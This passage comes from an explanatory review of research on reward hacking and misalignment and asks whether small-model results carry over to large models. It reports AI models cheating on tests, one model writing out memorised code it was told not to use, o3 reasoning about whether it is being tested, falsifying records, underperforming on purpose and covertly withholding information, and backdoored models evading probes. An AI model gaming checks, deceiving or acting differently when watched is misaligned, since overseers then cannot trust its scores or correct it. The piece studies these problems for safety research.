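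The rates also depend heavily on the test. On the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating probability of 11%, the lowest of any model, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. Muse Spark 1.3 came next at 39%, while Gemini and DeepSeek models reached 75% and Grok 78%. Both tests place Claude Opus 5.5 far below Grok, but a cheating rate of 4% or 11% means little without a description of the scenarios.

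Neither comparison shows how the behaviour arose. Gray Swan says that models often learn it in training, when passing a check earns a reward whether or not the model has done the task. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) gives an example of the behaviour. In a test, the security company Irregular explicitly prohibited the Chinese model from writing out code it had memorised, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers.

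If a training program checked only the final answer, it would give the same reward to an answer that broke the rule as to one that followed it. If breaking the rule also made a correct answer more likely, PPO would favour breaking it. A model that has memorised little code gains less from this shortcut, so a small run could pass the same test even if the reward was unsafe.

### Reasoning about the reward

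The theory of overoptimisation treats the reward as a fixed function of the prompt and the answer. Policies that reason at length can also reason about how the answer will be graded. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the given scenario, and traces it through the training of o3, a reasoning model released in 2025.

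The researchers studied a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. During this training, the share of answers on alignment tests containing a remark that this might be such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks were alignment tests. Reasoning about grading and oversight in general also became more common on ordinary engineering tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one test the length stayed about the same while the share rose steadily.

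This is evidence that the model developed a new behaviour under ordinary rewards, but not that it had become hostile. In the test the researchers examined most closely, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated without a clear trend. Successful reward hacking remained very rare in training, and the researchers found no sign of a malicious persona.

Later safety training reduced metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7% of answers and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7% in a test of whether the model would falsify records under pressure. But in a test of deliberate underperformance, it increased metagaming from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI does not yet know whether the large fall in the falsification test means the model now acts well for good reasons or has stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

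Metagaming appears to be rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's turns. Alignment tests give a model much more reason to consider who is watching.

Someone extrapolating from a small run can't assume that a measured score will still represent behaviour elsewhere. Suppose a policy behaves well in 99% of the situations it takes for tests and in 90% of the others. If it recognises every test, the experimenter measures 99%, and collecting more test results only narrows the error bars around the wrong number. A small model that can't recognise tests doesn't have this problem, so its scores can't show whether a larger model will.

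*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports work by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research on covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information. Training the models to reason about a specification that forbids these actions reduced their rate from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI cautions that the models' better recognition of tests may have affected these results.

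### Small models that misbehave

Small models can show some of this behaviour when researchers deliberately induce it. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on narrowly harmful examples and produced broader misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. The behaviour therefore doesn't require a large network, and a misaligned model of this size takes little compute to study. But because the researchers chose the training examples for their effect, the result doesn't show how often ordinary rewards would produce such misalignment.

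Other experiments use reinforcement learning but make the flaw in the reward easier to find. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat in the company's coding environments also misbehaved on unrelated tests. Outsiders could not check this directly because Anthropic's models and training methods are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute therefore repeated the work with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters, described in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

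They built programming tasks with known loopholes and told the models about them. In some runs, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. In others, the researchers first trained the model on about 70,000 invented articles and papers that described them. In the earlier calculation, both methods raise the chance that the policy tries an exploit. The runs can therefore show what happens after a policy finds a loophole, but not whether it would have found one unaided.

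All four models learned to cheat when the prompt described the loopholes, at most settings of the KL penalty. With the invented documents alone, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but the two GPT-OSS models did not. Wider misalignment appeared much less consistently. The table shows results for the Olmo models after training on the documents, with two random seeds each. The overall score averages six tests, including one called Frame Colleague.

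| Model | Overall misalignment | Frame Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo, 7B, seed 1 | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo, 7B, seed 2 | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo, 32B, seed 1 | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo, 32B, seed 2 | 5.7% | 15% |

A single test accounts for much of the overall score. In the first 7B run, the other five tests averaged only about 2.4%. The increase over a comparable run without loopholes was less certain for the 7B model than for the 32B one, because the 7B model became slightly more misaligned even when it couldn't cheat. For the 32B model, training on the documents raised the score before any reinforcement learning, which the Anthropic researchers had not seen in their own experiments.

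Size had no consistent effect either. The 7B model scored higher than the 32B model after training on the documents, but lower (4.0% against 6.4%) when the prompt described the loopholes and there was no KL penalty. The results from Golechha and colleagues support the claim that cheating can spread to other behaviour in open models, including a fairly small one, but they can't be used to predict how much it will spread in a particular model.

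Golechha and colleagues also observed that the 32B model more often wrote reasoning that looked like an honest attempt at the problem and then cheated when trained with a KL penalty (β = 0.02) than with no penalty. They don't claim to have established the cause, but the way the penalty works could explain it. The penalty applies to every token, so a policy can keep most of a long answer close to the reference policy and change only the few tokens that earn the reward. A low divergence is then only weak evidence that the reasoning describes what the model goes on to do.

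#### A new behaviour without chosen examples

Small models can also develop unexpected behaviour under an ordinary reward. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics problems and rewarded only correct final answers. The model's written reasoning became strange, and in one example it confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it.

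The reward allows this because it doesn't depend on the reasoning. Suppose a plain explanation and a garbled one each lead to the correct answer 90% of the time. A policy that writes the plain explanation 99% of the time and a policy that writes the garbled one 99% of the time both have an average reward of 0.9, but the KL divergence between them is 4.5 nats. Sullivan and Koller prove that rewarding only correct answers puts no upper limit on the distance from human language, whereas supervised fine-tuning does limit it.

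Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting a model's distance from human language limits the highest reward it can reach, and conclude that developers may have to choose between readable reasoning and performance. The proof doesn't fully support that conclusion, because its measure of distance covers the answers as well as the reasoning. A model that gives more correct answers than people do counts as further from human language, even if its reasoning is clear. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the distance can come entirely from the answers, but argue that correct answers after mistaken human reasoning would still change what that reasoning means.

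The KL penalty in a standard RLHF run would tend to suppress the drift. At β = 0.05, it subtracts 0.225 points when the reasoning in the example moves from plain to garbled, and the move earns no extra reward. Reasoning training often omits the penalty, so an experimenter who tested only standard RLHF could miss a behaviour that a model of the same size shows without the penalty.

#### Whether the misbehaviour is the same

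A small model with planted misbehaviour is most useful if the same behaviour in a large model has the same internal causes, but some evidence suggests the causes may differ. Researchers have found a malicious persona in models fine-tuned on harmful examples, but this persona was absent from o3's reasoning, even when o3 took misaligned actions.

Detection methods may not carry over either. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared. Similar probes had separated that model's good and bad programs with a score of 99.3%, where 50% is chance. On the model that Wen and colleagues had trained with PPO, the probe did little better than chance.

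They conclude that planted deception is a poor test for methods meant to catch unplanned deception. But faults in their training setup could explain at least part of the result more simply. If missing instructions or too little space caused many of the wrong programs, the network may have contained no sign of deception for the probe to find.
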